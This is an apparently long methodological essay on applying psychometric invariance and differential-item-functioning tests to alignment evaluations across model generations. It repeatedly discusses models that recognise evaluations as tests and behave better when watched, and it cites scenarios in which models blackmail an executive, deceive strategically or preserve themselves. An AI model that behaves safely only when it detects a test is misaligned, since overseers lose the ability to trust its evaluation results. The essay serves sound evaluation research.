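Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and researchers disagreed about whether people had become more intelligent. In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, Wicherts and colleagues (2004) reanalysed five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia in which an earlier and a later cohort had taken the same test. They fitted the same sequence of models, with cohort as the group.

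Invariance did not hold, mainly because the intercepts differed between cohorts. The changes on some subtests did not match what a rise in the underlying abilities would produce, so people from different cohorts with the same abilities would have different expected scores on those subtests. Abilities may still have risen, but the rise in scores can't be used to measure by how much. Experience with tests is one plausible contributor to the differences, because a cohort that has taken many multiple-choice tests may guess more readily and manage its time better.

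The study by Wicherts and colleagues is the closest human precedent for comparing model generations, since it compares successive groups on the same items as average scores rise. The groups also differ in their familiarity with tests, which for language models could include training on text about the evaluation. Wicherts and colleagues had an advantage over an auditor because people in a cohort are largely independent of one another, while related models are not.

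Researchers who compare values across cultures disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. As Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *GYROval*, Welzel and others argue that strict invariance is an excessive demand and an overstated problem, while Meuleman and others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Didenko and colleagues settle for a weaker property, which is that models keep a similar order. Their benchmark of cultural values ranked 20 language models similarly across topics and roles, and 11 of them similarly across two languages and two sampling temperatures, even where the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

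A stable ranking would be enough for an auditor who only wants to know which of several current models is safest, but it is less reassuring for comparing generations. If every newer model gains ten points because it recognises the suite as a test, the newer models will rank above the older ones on every topic and in every language.

### What happened to human questionnaires

There is more evidence on invariance between people and language models than between generations of models, and most of it is against invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), as summarised by Sühr and colleagues, found that models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary in the patterns seen in people. Some models gave the same answer to opposite statements, which produces an average score close to the human one.

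Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and asked them to answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. They used a network method that groups items by how strongly they are connected, then applied the same sequence of tests. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected groups of items however much information it received, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. No comparison between people and their simulated twins passed the test of equal loadings, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. Items can therefore form the same groups for people and models and still have different loadings.

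In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) explain how such failures can arise. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, including personality scales, risk questionnaires and gambling choices. Many personality scales contain both forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent with a *response bias*, a habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the statement, gives the same answer to both.

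Meyer and colleagues turn this into a test. Let θ be a respondent's trait, b its bias and m the midpoint of the scale. The expected averages are then

forward items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b

If the trait θ and the bias b are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The covariance is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias.

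Among 20,993 people, the correlation between forward and reversed items ran from −.69 to −.82 on the five personality traits. Among the 56 models it ran from +.61 to +.81, so the sign was wrong on every trait. The correlations were still between +.55 and +.74 after excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every statement. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

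This makes internal consistency a poor guide. Researchers often measure it with Cronbach's α, which approaches 1 when all the items of a scale rise and fall together. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' α was 0.85 to 0.96, which is normally considered excellent. On balanced instruments, it fell to about zero or below. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 for models and −.41 for people.

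More capable models had less bias. The ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 on a measure of absolute bias, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human profile, but size made little difference among the open-weight models. If the trend continues across generations, a questionnaire could measure mostly bias in an older generation and more of the trait in a newer one. Its structure would change because the newer models' answers are less biased.

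It is uncertain how far this extends to alignment items. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk at temperature zero, and a blackmail scenario has no scale with two ends. Still, many sycophancy suites are one-sided in the same way, because the user is always wrong and disagreeing is always the safe answer. Training a model to disagree more often, whether or not the user is right, therefore improves its score on every item.

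Adding items where the user is right exposes this. Suppose the newer generation disagrees more often whether or not the user is right, so its safe rate rises from 70% to 85% when the user is wrong and falls from 90% to 75% when the user is right. The safe rate on the original suite rises by 15 points, while the rate on the balanced suite stays at 80%. In the factor model, the intercepts of the two kinds of item move in opposite directions, which the scalar test can detect. Balanced items do not help against evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will give the safe response in both cases.

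The order of the options can create the same problem in a forced choice. The option that raised the score came second in 129 of the 141 *GYROval* items whose direction Didenko and colleagues could classify, and they kept the order fixed in the main run. They acknowledge that any preference for the second option would add a constant to a model's score.

### A general factor of alignment

The most detailed factor results for alignment behaviour come from Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming. Many scenarios run over several turns, with a simulated user who increases the pressure if the model shows weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the model shows the problematic behaviour)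 to 5 (exemplary). Its scores correlated at .84 with human scores on 50 conversations.

Petrova and Burden then ran a principal component analysis on the table of 37 behaviours by 24 models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Only the first was larger than random data would produce. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of .54, and Cronbach's α was .978. They conclude that alignment behaves as a single construct, much like the general factor in human intelligence, and suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours could represent the rest.

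Strategic deception had the highest loading on the general factor, at .963. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that generally well-aligned models preserve themselves less. But if they scored self-preservation as they did the other behaviours, with 5 as exemplary, the negative loading suggests that models with good scores on other behaviours did slightly worse on self-preservation. The loading is too small to support either reading well. The component accounts for about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores, and a correlation of −.113 among 24 models has a 95% interval from about −.49 to .30. The safest conclusion is that self-preservation has no clear relation to the general factor in this sample, which is a good enough reason to report it separately.

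None of this establishes invariance across generations. Petrova and Burden analysed all the models together, which forced the loadings to be the same for every model, and they never estimated separate intercepts. Splitting the sample wouldn't solve this, because with 12 models in each half, the covariances among the 37 behaviours would not contain enough information to fit the factor model. Petrova and Burden warn that the structure may not be stable in such a small sample, and they list tracking successive releases as future work.

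Pooling two groups of models can even create a general factor that exists in neither group. Suppose there are 12 older and 12 newer models, and the 37 behaviours are uncorrelated within each group. The newer models score two within-group standard deviations higher on every behaviour because they recognise the scenarios as tests. Across all 24 models, any two behaviours then correlate at about .5, and the first component explains roughly 51% of the variance. These figures are not far from the actual sample's. That sample has at least one division of this kind, since closed models averaged 4.05 and open models 3.41.

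The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may also contribute. If it prefers a certain style, a model that writes in that style scores better on all 37 behaviours. The people in the validation study mostly agreed with the judge's scores but often disagreed with its reasons. Agreement on which specific failures had occurred was very low (F1 of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). The high α can't rule out a shared bias either, since Meyer and colleagues found nearly as high values on scales that measured almost nothing but such a bias.

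A single strong component across the suite also doesn't guarantee that the items within each behaviour measure only one dimension. Researchers have found several dimensions within the harmful-request benchmark HarmBench alone.

### The link with capability

Petrova and Burden checked whether their general factor simply measured capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the factor and the index had a correlation of .72. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in alignment, leaving nearly half unexplained. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about .40 to .88, so the share explained could be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

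*Safetywashing* (2024) raised this question by comparing chat models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and training compute. Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, according to a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The paper's title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The models it studied are now several generations old, so its correlations may not describe current models, but the same risk applies directly to audits that reuse old items.

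In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure, as distinct from being mistaken. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A benchmark that scored only whether statements were true would have shown improvement with size. A sycophancy item likewise needs to separate knowing the right answer from yielding to the user.

A correlation with capability does not by itself show that the items are biased. The trait itself may rise with capability, because the developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Or the items may be easier for capable models because they understand more or recognise the test. Any of these would produce a correlation like .72. A low correlation does not prove invariance either, since honesty could decline with capability while the items became easier to pass, and the two changes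 would cancel out.

### Letting the items vary with capability

Dividing models into an older and a newer generation throws away information about capability. A small new model may be weaker than a large old one, and the boundary between the groups is partly arbitrary. *Moderated factor analysis*, which Bauer and Hussong developed in 2009 for combining psychological studies, replaces the group label with one or more continuous variables. For item i and a model with capability score c, the parameters become

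τ_i(c) = τ_i0 + τ_i1·c

λ_i(c) = λ_i0 + λ_i1·c

The average and spread of the trait can also depend on c. The item is invariant with respect to capability if τ_i1 and λ_i1 are both zero. The earlier example fits this form if c is measured in standard deviations from the average model, the loading stays at 0.8, and the intercept is 3.0 + 0.25c. At ξ = 1, the expected score is then 3.8 for a model of average capability and 4.3 for a model two standard deviations above average.

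The method can also separate influences that a generation label combines. An auditor could add release date to see whether an item has become easier for newer models of the same capability, perhaps because material about it has entered the training data. Adding a measure of how well each model distinguishes tests from real use could show whether an item's intercept depends on test recognition after controlling for capability, although test recognition and capability may be too closely related for the data to separate.

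The analyst still needs anchor items, because intercepts that rise with capability in proportion to the loadings look the same as a rise in the trait. This means assuming that τ_i1 is zero for at least some items, and the estimated gain in safety depends on which items are chosen. The data can still show, for example, that the blackmail item improves faster with capability than the anchors do.

Existing data would barely support such an analysis. Two extra parameters for each of 37 behaviours makes 74, and Petrova and Burden had capability scores for only 19 models. Reducing the suite to six category scores would leave 12 extra parameters, which is still a lot for 19 models, and would hide any shifts that cancel out within a category. Capability in their sample is probably also correlated with developer and with whether a model is open or closed, so an apparent effect of capability on an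 item could come from the safety training at two or three companies.

A smaller analysis might be feasible, because Petrova and Burden have published their scenarios and scores. An auditor could select a few behaviours in advance, such as sycophancy and strategic deception, use some others as anchors, and let only the intercepts vary with capability. The auditor should then repeat the analysis with different anchors and with each developer's models left out in turn. A shift that persists in both checks would be worth examining item by item.

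## Testing single items for differential functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if older and newer models with the same latent trait θ give the safe response at different rates. Analysts can't observe θ directly, so they estimate it from the models' responses to other items in the suite, some of which may also show DIF. Most of the work in a DIF analysis is handling this circularity.

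The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose anchor items that probably work the same way in both generations. If there is no good reason to prefer some items, start with all of them.
2. Match the models. Give each one a score on the anchors, or estimate its θ from them, and compare models with similar values.
3. Test each item for a difference between the generations that remains after matching.
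4. Purify the anchors by removing the items that show such a difference.
5. Match the models again on the remaining anchors and retest every item, including the removed ones. Repeat until the set of anchors stops changing.

Purification can correct for starting with some items that shifted, but only up to a point. Suppose a suite has ten items with a discrimination of 1. Four become one unit of θ easier for newer models, the other six stay the same, and the models' true θ doesn't change. An analyst who starts with all ten items will estimate that θ rose by about 0.4, the average shift. The four items then look 0.6 too easy for newer models, and the other six look 0.4 too hard. Removing the four items with the largest differences makes the apparent rise in θ disappear, and the remaining six then look stable.

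If six of the ten items become easier instead, the estimated rise is 0.6. The four unchanged items then show the largest differences, so the analyst removes them and keeps the six shifted items as anchors. The analyst wrongly concludes that θ rose by one unit and that four items became harder.

### A Mantel-Haenszel example

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the simplest way to carry out the third step. The analyst sorts the models into a few bands by anchor score and compares the odds of a safe response within each band. In this invented example, 50 older and 50 newer models each respond once to the item under test:

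| Anchor score | Older: safe / unsafe | Newer: safe / unsafe | Odds ratio (older / newer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 12 / 8 | 16 / 4 | 0.38 |
| High | 8 / 2 | 19 / 1 | 0.21 |

In band s, let A and B be the numbers of safe and unsafe responses from older models, C and D the same for newer models, and N the total. The common odds ratio combines the bands:

α_MH = Σ(A_s D_s / N_s) / Σ(B_s C_s / N_s)

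The numerator is 20/30 + 48/40 + 8/30 = 2.13 and the denominator is 80/30 + 128/40 + 38/30 = 7.13, so the ratio is 0.299. At a similar anchor score, an older model's odds of responding safely are about 30% of a newer model's.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US organisation that develops exams, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 ln(0.299) = 2.84

A positive value means the item is easier for the newer generation. The standard error is about 1.21, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.2.

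ETS sorts items into three classes by the size of the difference and its statistical significance. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* lists the rules in log-odds units. On the delta scale they are roughly as follows:

- Class C (moderate to large): Δ is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly beyond 1.
- Class B (slight to moderate): Δ is at least 1 in either direction and significantly different from 0, but the item doesn't qualify for C.
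- Class A (negligible): everything else.

The estimate of 2.84 is almost twice the size that class C requires. It also differs significantly from 0, since 2.84/1.21 is about 2.3. But it is only (2.84 − 1)/1.21, or about 1.5, standard errors above 1, which is less than the 1.645 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level. The item therefore belongs to class B, even though the sample of 100 respondents is larger than the one Stewart and colleagues had for their audit of a safety benchmark. With 200 respondents and the same proportions, the item would be in class C.

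Related models make the problem worse. If the 100 models carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error rises to about 1.72. The estimate is then no longer significantly different from 0, and the item drops to class A. An auditor who reported only the class would call the difference negligible when the sample is too small to measure it, so the report should also give Δ and its interval. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines ETS's minimum sample requirements and the strictness of its flagging rules.

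In the example, matching accounts for only part of the raw difference. The newer models responded safely in 86% of cases and the older ones in 60%. If the older models were distributed across the bands like the newer ones, their rate would be 66%. About 6 of the 26 percentage points are associated with the newer models' higher anchor scores, and the other 20 remain after matching. Some of those 20 points may reflect a difference in θ, because newer models probably score a little higher than older ones within each band. Narrower bands would match the models more closely but leave fewer of them in each.

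An auditor with ten runs per model can use all of them to estimate the odds ratio, but should calculate the standard error by resampling whole models, not single runs. A band in which every model responds safely adds nothing to either sum, so a saturated item provides almost no information for the test.

Testing many items produces false alarms. In a suite of 40 unaffected items, a 5% significance threshold will flag two on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of exam items show differential functioning, a sizeable share of the flags could be false. Stricter thresholds reduce this share but miss more of the items that really differ.

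### Logistic regression and Lord's χ²

The Mantel-Haenszel test works best for *uniform* DIF, in which the same generation does better on the item at every level of θ. In *non-uniform* DIF, the difference between generations changes with θ. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 in both generations but its discrimination falls from 1.5 to 0.5. At θ = −1, older models respond safely in 18% of runs and newer ones in 38%. At θ = 1, older models respond safely in 82% of runs and newer ones in 62%. The differences in the low and high bands have opposite signs, so the common odds ratio can come out close to 1 and the test can miss both.

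Logistic regression can detect either kind. The analyst fits

log-odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG,

where G is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF. A β₃ different from zero indicates that the item discriminates differently in the two generations. Testing both coefficients together checks for DIF of any kind, while testing β₃ alone checks whether it is non-uniform.

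The analyst can also replace G with a continuous capability score, as in moderated factor analysis. If the coefficient on capability is 0.4 per standard deviation, two models with the same θ but capabilities two standard deviations apart differ by 0.8 in their log-odds of responding safely. If the less capable model responds safely half the time, the more capable one does so 69% of the time. The regression can separate the effects of capability and θ only if the sample includes some models with high capability and low θ and others with the reverse.

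Lord's χ² compares the item curves directly. The analyst estimates an item's discrimination a and difficulty b separately in each generation, uses the anchors to put both sets of estimates on one scale, and tests whether they differ. If the errors in a and b are independent, the statistic is

χ² = (a_new − a_old)² / (SE²(a_new) + SE²(a_old)) + (b_new − b_old)² / (SE²(b_new) + SE²(b_old)).

Suppose the discrimination a falls from 1.5 to 1.2, b falls from 0 to −1, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.3. Then χ² is 0.09/0.18 + 1/0.18, or about 6.06, just above the 5% threshold of 5.99. A standard error of 0.3 for a discrimination of 1.5 requires more than a hundred independent models in each generation, even if the analyst knows their θ exactly, so few alignment audits could use this test on their own data.

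| Test | Best suited to | Main weakness in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | A first check with few models and two generations | Can miss non-uniform DIF; bands may be nearly empty |
| Logistic regression | Non-uniform DIF, or capability as a continuous variable | Unstable when nearly all models in one group pass |
| Lord's χ² | Large sets of models with well-estimated item curves | Needs far more models than most audits have |

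### Matching on a score that mixes several traits

Even a correct test can flag sound items if the matching score combines attributes that don't vary together. Stewart and colleagues encountered this problem with HarmBench. The 398 items they analyzed consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two judge models scored every response, which passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

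The researchers first tested whether a single trait could explain the responses. They hid 20% of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each model predicted the hidden ones (lower is better). The best model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with a separate trait for each type of item and 0.255 for one with a separate trait for each of seven subject areas.

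The copyright items stood out most. Their trait correlated at only 0.451 with the trait for direct requests and 0.603 with the one for contextual requests, while those two correlated at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a request as harmful. But copyright isn't the whole explanation, because two traits still predicted the hidden responses better than one after those items were removed (0.278 with two traits, 0.293 with one).

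They then looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between the OpenAI and Anthropic models in their sample. To set a strict threshold, they simulated 5,000 tables with no DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and chose the value that only 5% of the tables exceeded. With models matched on overall refusal score, 13 items exceeded the threshold in the Mantel-Haenszel test and 17 in a logistic regression. When they matched models separately on each type of item, the numbers fell to 1 and 2. Matching by subject area left 2 and 5, nearly all of them about cybercrime.

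Matching models on a broad score can itself cause items to be flagged. Suppose one developer's model passes 90% of copyright items and 70% of the others, while another developer's model passes 60% of copyright items and 80% of the others. If a quarter of the items concern copyright, both models pass 75% overall, and the analyst treats them as equally safe. The copyright items then seem to favour the first developer and the rest seem to favour the second, although each item may fairly measure its own trait.

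Stewart and colleagues caution that real differences between developers may remain. They estimated the narrower scores from the same items they were testing, so those scores could absorb a developer's particular strength in one type of request. The number of flagged items also drops less under a less strict criterion. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 items under the overall score and 50 under the three narrower ones, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Related items tend to exceed their thresholds together, so the excess isn't proof of DIF, but the narrower matching did not remove every sign of it.

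An audit across generations should match models within one construct. If newer models have improved more on blackmail than on sycophancy, matching them with older models on a combined score will make the blackmail items look too easy and the sycophancy items too hard, because the score treats two traits as one.

Stewart and colleagues didn't compare generations, although their models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and from Claude 3 to Claude Haiku 4.5. The OpenAI group includes three versions of GPT-3.5 that are older than any Claude model in the sample, so some of the difference between developers could be due to generation. The response data are public, so another researcher could regroup the models by release date, but with so few models from each developer, this would probably detect only large shifts.

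Their comparison of 48 closed models with 33 open ones is harder to interpret. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open ones 50.7%, but no item exceeded the strict threshold under any form of matching. The items may work the same way for both groups, and closed models may refuse harmful requests more readily. But the test would give the same result if every item were easier for closed models by the same amount.

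### When every item shifts together

As the two-parameter model showed earlier, making every item easier by the same amount produces the same responses as an equal rise in θ.

For example, three items might have discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A model at θ = 0 responds safely in 82%, 50% and 18% of runs, and its successor does so in 95%, 82% and 50%. The successor may have moved to θ = 1, or it may still be at θ = 0 with every item one unit easier for it. More models, runs or items of the same kind can't show which is true. Purification can't either, because no item stands out from the others to be removed.

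An analyst can use the responses to estimate how items shift relative to each other. Suppose all the blackmail items become easier by 1.5 and all the sycophancy items by 0.5, with no change in θ. The analyst can detect the difference of 1 between these shifts. With the sycophancy items as anchors, the blackmail items look too easy by 1, and newer models seem to have gained 0.5 in safety. If the blackmail items are the anchors instead, the sycophancy items look too hard by 1, and the apparent gain is 1.5. Both analyses fit the data equally well, and both overestimate the gain, which is actually zero.

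A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis does not detect the part of a shift that all items share, because the anchor items shift too. If newer models recognised a whole suite as a test, the analysis could therefore flag nothing. In practice they would probably recognise some scenarios more easily than others, and the analysis could flag the most obvious ones, but it would still understate how far those items had shifted. A result with no flags is good evidence against a problem confined to a few items, such as an outdated detail in one scenario, but it is hardly any evidence against general test recognition.

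Better statistics won't remove this limit, so the analyst needs anchors with evidence of stability that doesn't come from the responses. The analyst could build a few items from ordinary work that neither generation can distinguish from real use. If newer models improved on the staged items but not on these, the staged items would show DIF. However, the anchors would have to measure the same construct as the staged items, and misbehaviour in ordinary work may be too rare to measure well.

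### Choosing anchors when many items have shifted

The study of harmful requests in ten languages by Zhang and colleagues gives a good picture of how difficult anchor selection is. Their 61 configurations received 315 prompts in each language and produced 1.9 million responses. In the notation used here, their model for configuration j, prompt i and language L is

P(safe) = σ(a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

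The term b_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ_L is how much harder a language makes all prompts. The term δ_jL lets a configuration be more or less safe in one language than in English. The remaining term, τ_iL, is the extra shift in one prompt's difficulty in one language, which is differential item functioning (DIF).

The term γ_L is a uniform shift of the kind that causes trouble for an audit. Zhang and colleagues could estimate it because every configuration responded in all ten languages, and they assumed that most of a configuration's safety carries over between languages. No model belongs to two generations, so an audit has no comparable link between generations, and a γ for the newer one would be indistinguishable from a rise in θ.

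The first attempts used standard methods for choosing anchors. Purification left no anchors, because a prompt that was stable in one language usually shifted in another. Also admitting prompts that almost every configuration passed or failed produced anchors with such a narrow range of difficulty that γ and τ became almost impossible to separate (they correlated at 0.943).

They then devised their own method. They kept the prompts that received a safe response between 5% and 95% of the time, calculated Lord's χ² between English and each of the other nine languages, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest average χ². The model pulled τ towards zero for these prompts without fixing it at zero.

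As a check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts by two other DIF statistics, which agreed only weakly with Lord's χ² (rank correlations of 0.36 for logistic regression and 0.24 for Mantel-Haenszel). The Mantel-Haenszel test gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language, because some bands were empty or nearly empty. The chosen anchors looked more stable than the other candidates, with a median logistic χ² of 20.0 against 51.8, but the average anchor still showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages. An auditor who used only one of these methods could get a rather different list of suspect items.

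Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had shifted. If the anchors were chosen at random, the percentage that had shifted would match the percentage in the first column.

| Prompts with DIF | Shifted anchors, if shifts go both ways | Shifted anchors, if all shifts go one way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
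| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When shifts in both directions balance out, the method works well even if half the prompts have shifted. When half of them shift in the same direction, it does worse than chance. As with purification in the ten-item example, the shifted prompts then look normal, so the method tends to flag the stable ones instead. The last column is probably more relevant to model generations, since better test recognition would tend to make many items easier at once. The simulation also had far more data than most audits, with ten responses from each of 61 configurations to every prompt in every language.

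Results from translated benchmarks suggest that widespread DIF is realistic. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Relative to these anchors, an average of 48.3% of the other items in a maths benchmark differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 31.8% in a general knowledge benchmark. Those items test capability, and a new language may change an item more than a new model generation does. But if a third of the items in an alignment suite became easier for newer models, the simulation suggests that between 8% and 34% of the anchors could be unsound.

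The choice of reference group matters too. Zhang and colleagues first used English as the reference, then refitted their model with each of the other nine languages instead. The resulting lists of the 100 prompts with the largest shifts shared, on average, a little over half their entries. That is far more than chance, but someone removing 100 prompts would still remove quite different ones depending on the reference. Auditors comparing three or more generations face the same choice.

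Some flagged prompts were clearly mistranslated. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing one. Overall, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme shifts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. A DIF test can identify items like these but can't explain why they shifted.

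### How flagged items affect small differences

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether DIF in single items changes the conclusion of a comparison. They used five capability benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi families.

The researchers divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using the models from one half, they estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each model family after adjusting for ability on several dimensions. After three rounds of purification, they kept the 50% of items with the smallest differences between families, while preserving the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. They used these items to score the models from the other half, then repeated the procedure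 with the halves swapped. This ensured that neither a model's own responses nor those of other models from the same account influenced which items were used to score it.

Zheng and Yang focused on *near-ties*, pairs of models from different families whose full scores differed by at most one percentage point. They counted how often the low-DIF items reversed the order of such a pair. Since any shorter test will reverse some close pairs, they compared this count with the counts from 1,000 random selections of items of equal length and similar composition.

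| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed by low-DIF items | Near-ties reversed by random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed 30.9–47.1% of near-ties, well above the rate for random items. On WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same. The overall rankings stayed much the same on all five benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 between the full and shortened tests.

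The size of the effect depends on the method. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a different statistical model, the excess over random items on MMLU fell from 24.4 to 9.2 percentage points. The effect remained significant on the same four benchmarks. Near-ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than under random selection, so part of the effect comes from using a different set of items rather than from model family.

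In comparisons between model generations, these results matter mostly for small improvements. If a newer model misbehaves one percentage point less often than its predecessor, the sign of that difference may depend on which items the auditor included. The choice of items is much less likely to reverse a fall from 50% to 18%. One point is not a sharp cutoff, however. Among models up to five points apart, the low-DIF items still reversed the order of 7.4–23.6% of pairs on the four affected benchmarks, compared with 2.2–5.9% for random items.

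An auditor can use this design by dividing developers into two halves, choosing low-DIF items with one half and comparing the generations in the other. Zheng and Yang had thousands of models, but an alignment audit with 30 models would leave 15 in each half, too few to identify low-DIF items reliably. It is still worth checking whether the conclusion holds without the items most suspected of DIF, provided the auditor also tries removing random sets of the same size.

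The low-DIF score isn't always the better one. ETS's *DIF Primer* gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with similar overall scores do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair on a general knowledge test. Similarly, if a developer has trained a model not to blackmail anyone, its scores on the blackmail items may improve more than its scores on the anchors. Those items would show DIF relative to a broad trait of safety, but if they were removed, the score would miss a real improvement.

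To look for an explanation of the family differences, Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls without knowing which were which. They found no content feature that reliably distinguished the two groups. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report differences tied to the correct answer instead. On BIG-Bench Hard, some models did better on items whose answer was "Yes" and others on items whose answer was "No". Two models' totals differed by only 14 of 5,761 items, but removing the estimated effect of such tendencies from their scores moved them hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

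None of these studies tests alignment items across generations. The closest work seems to be a 2026 Stanford course project by Keao Xu, which Zheng and Yang cite. According to its title, it examines how stable item parameters are across model generations and architecture families on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by capability.

### Job applicants and people already in the job

Psychologists have studied a human parallel to test recognition. Job applicants who take a personality questionnaire know that an employer will judge their answers, while incumbents, who already have the job, usually have less at stake. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) combined the results of many studies and found that applicants scored higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and emotional stability by a little under half a standard deviation. The gap could mean that the groups really differ or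 that the situation changes how people answer, and the same uncertainty applies to newer models.

Studies of single items have produced conflicting results. Stark and colleagues (2001) compared applicants with non-applicants on the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire and found differential functioning in both items and scales, which they interpreted as evidence of faking. Robie, Zickar and Schmit (2001) compared applicants with incumbents on another questionnaire and found few items that worked differently.

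The results of factor studies also conflict. Schmit and Ryan (1993) found that the usual five personality factors fitted students' answers but not job applicants' answers, which also reflected a general picture of the ideal employee. Smith, Hanges and Dickson (2001) found the same five-factor structure in job applicants, current employees and students.

The questionnaires and comparison groups differed, which may account for much of the conflict. Incumbents may also want to impress their employer, so comparing them with applicants can understate the effect of being under assessment. The finding of little DIF doesn't rule out faking. If applicants exaggerate by about the same amount on every item of a conscientiousness scale, their scores rise and no item stands out. The same pattern would appear if employers attracted unusually conscientious applicants.

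## Finding out by experiment why an item behaves differently

A DIF test may flag the blackmail item, but it doesn't show why the item behaves differently. Newer models may find the story implausible, understand it better or have trained on similar stories, and any of these could produce the same odds ratio. Comparing generations on the same text can't separate these explanations, because the generations differ in many ways. An experimenter instead changes the text and gives both versions to the same model. If each run receives a version at random, any difference in responses beyond chance comes from the change in the text.

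Experiments can also reveal a shift common to all items, which no analysis of the original responses can do. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a safe response are a(θ − b). If an item has difficulty b₁ in its original form and b₂ in a more realistic form, the same model's log-odds on the two versions differ by

a(θ − b₁) − a(θ − b₂) = a(b₂ − b₁).

The trait θ cancels out, so the experimenter needs no anchor items. If test recognition made every item one unit easier for newer models, a DIF analysis would miss the shift. The experiment would detect it, because the newer models would misbehave more often on every realistic version than on the original, while the older models would hardly change. The realistic versions take the place of anchors, so they have to function the same way in both generations. If newer models still recognize some of them as tests, the experiment will understate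 the shift.

### Comprehension questions

The experiment that requires the least work extends the comprehension check from the scenario review. The auditor can measure how often each model understands the item by asking it questions with fixed answers in separate runs, such as where the mistake in the flawed proof lies.

Suppose an older model blackmails in 18% of scored runs and identifies the executive's affair as leverage in 60% of the question runs. A model can't use leverage it hasn't noticed, so its blackmail rate when it notices is about 18/60, or 30%. The true rate is probably higher, because the question draws attention to the affair and makes 60% an overestimate of how often the model notices it in scored runs. A newer model that always notices the leverage and blackmails in 18% of runs would therefore be safer, despite the identical score.

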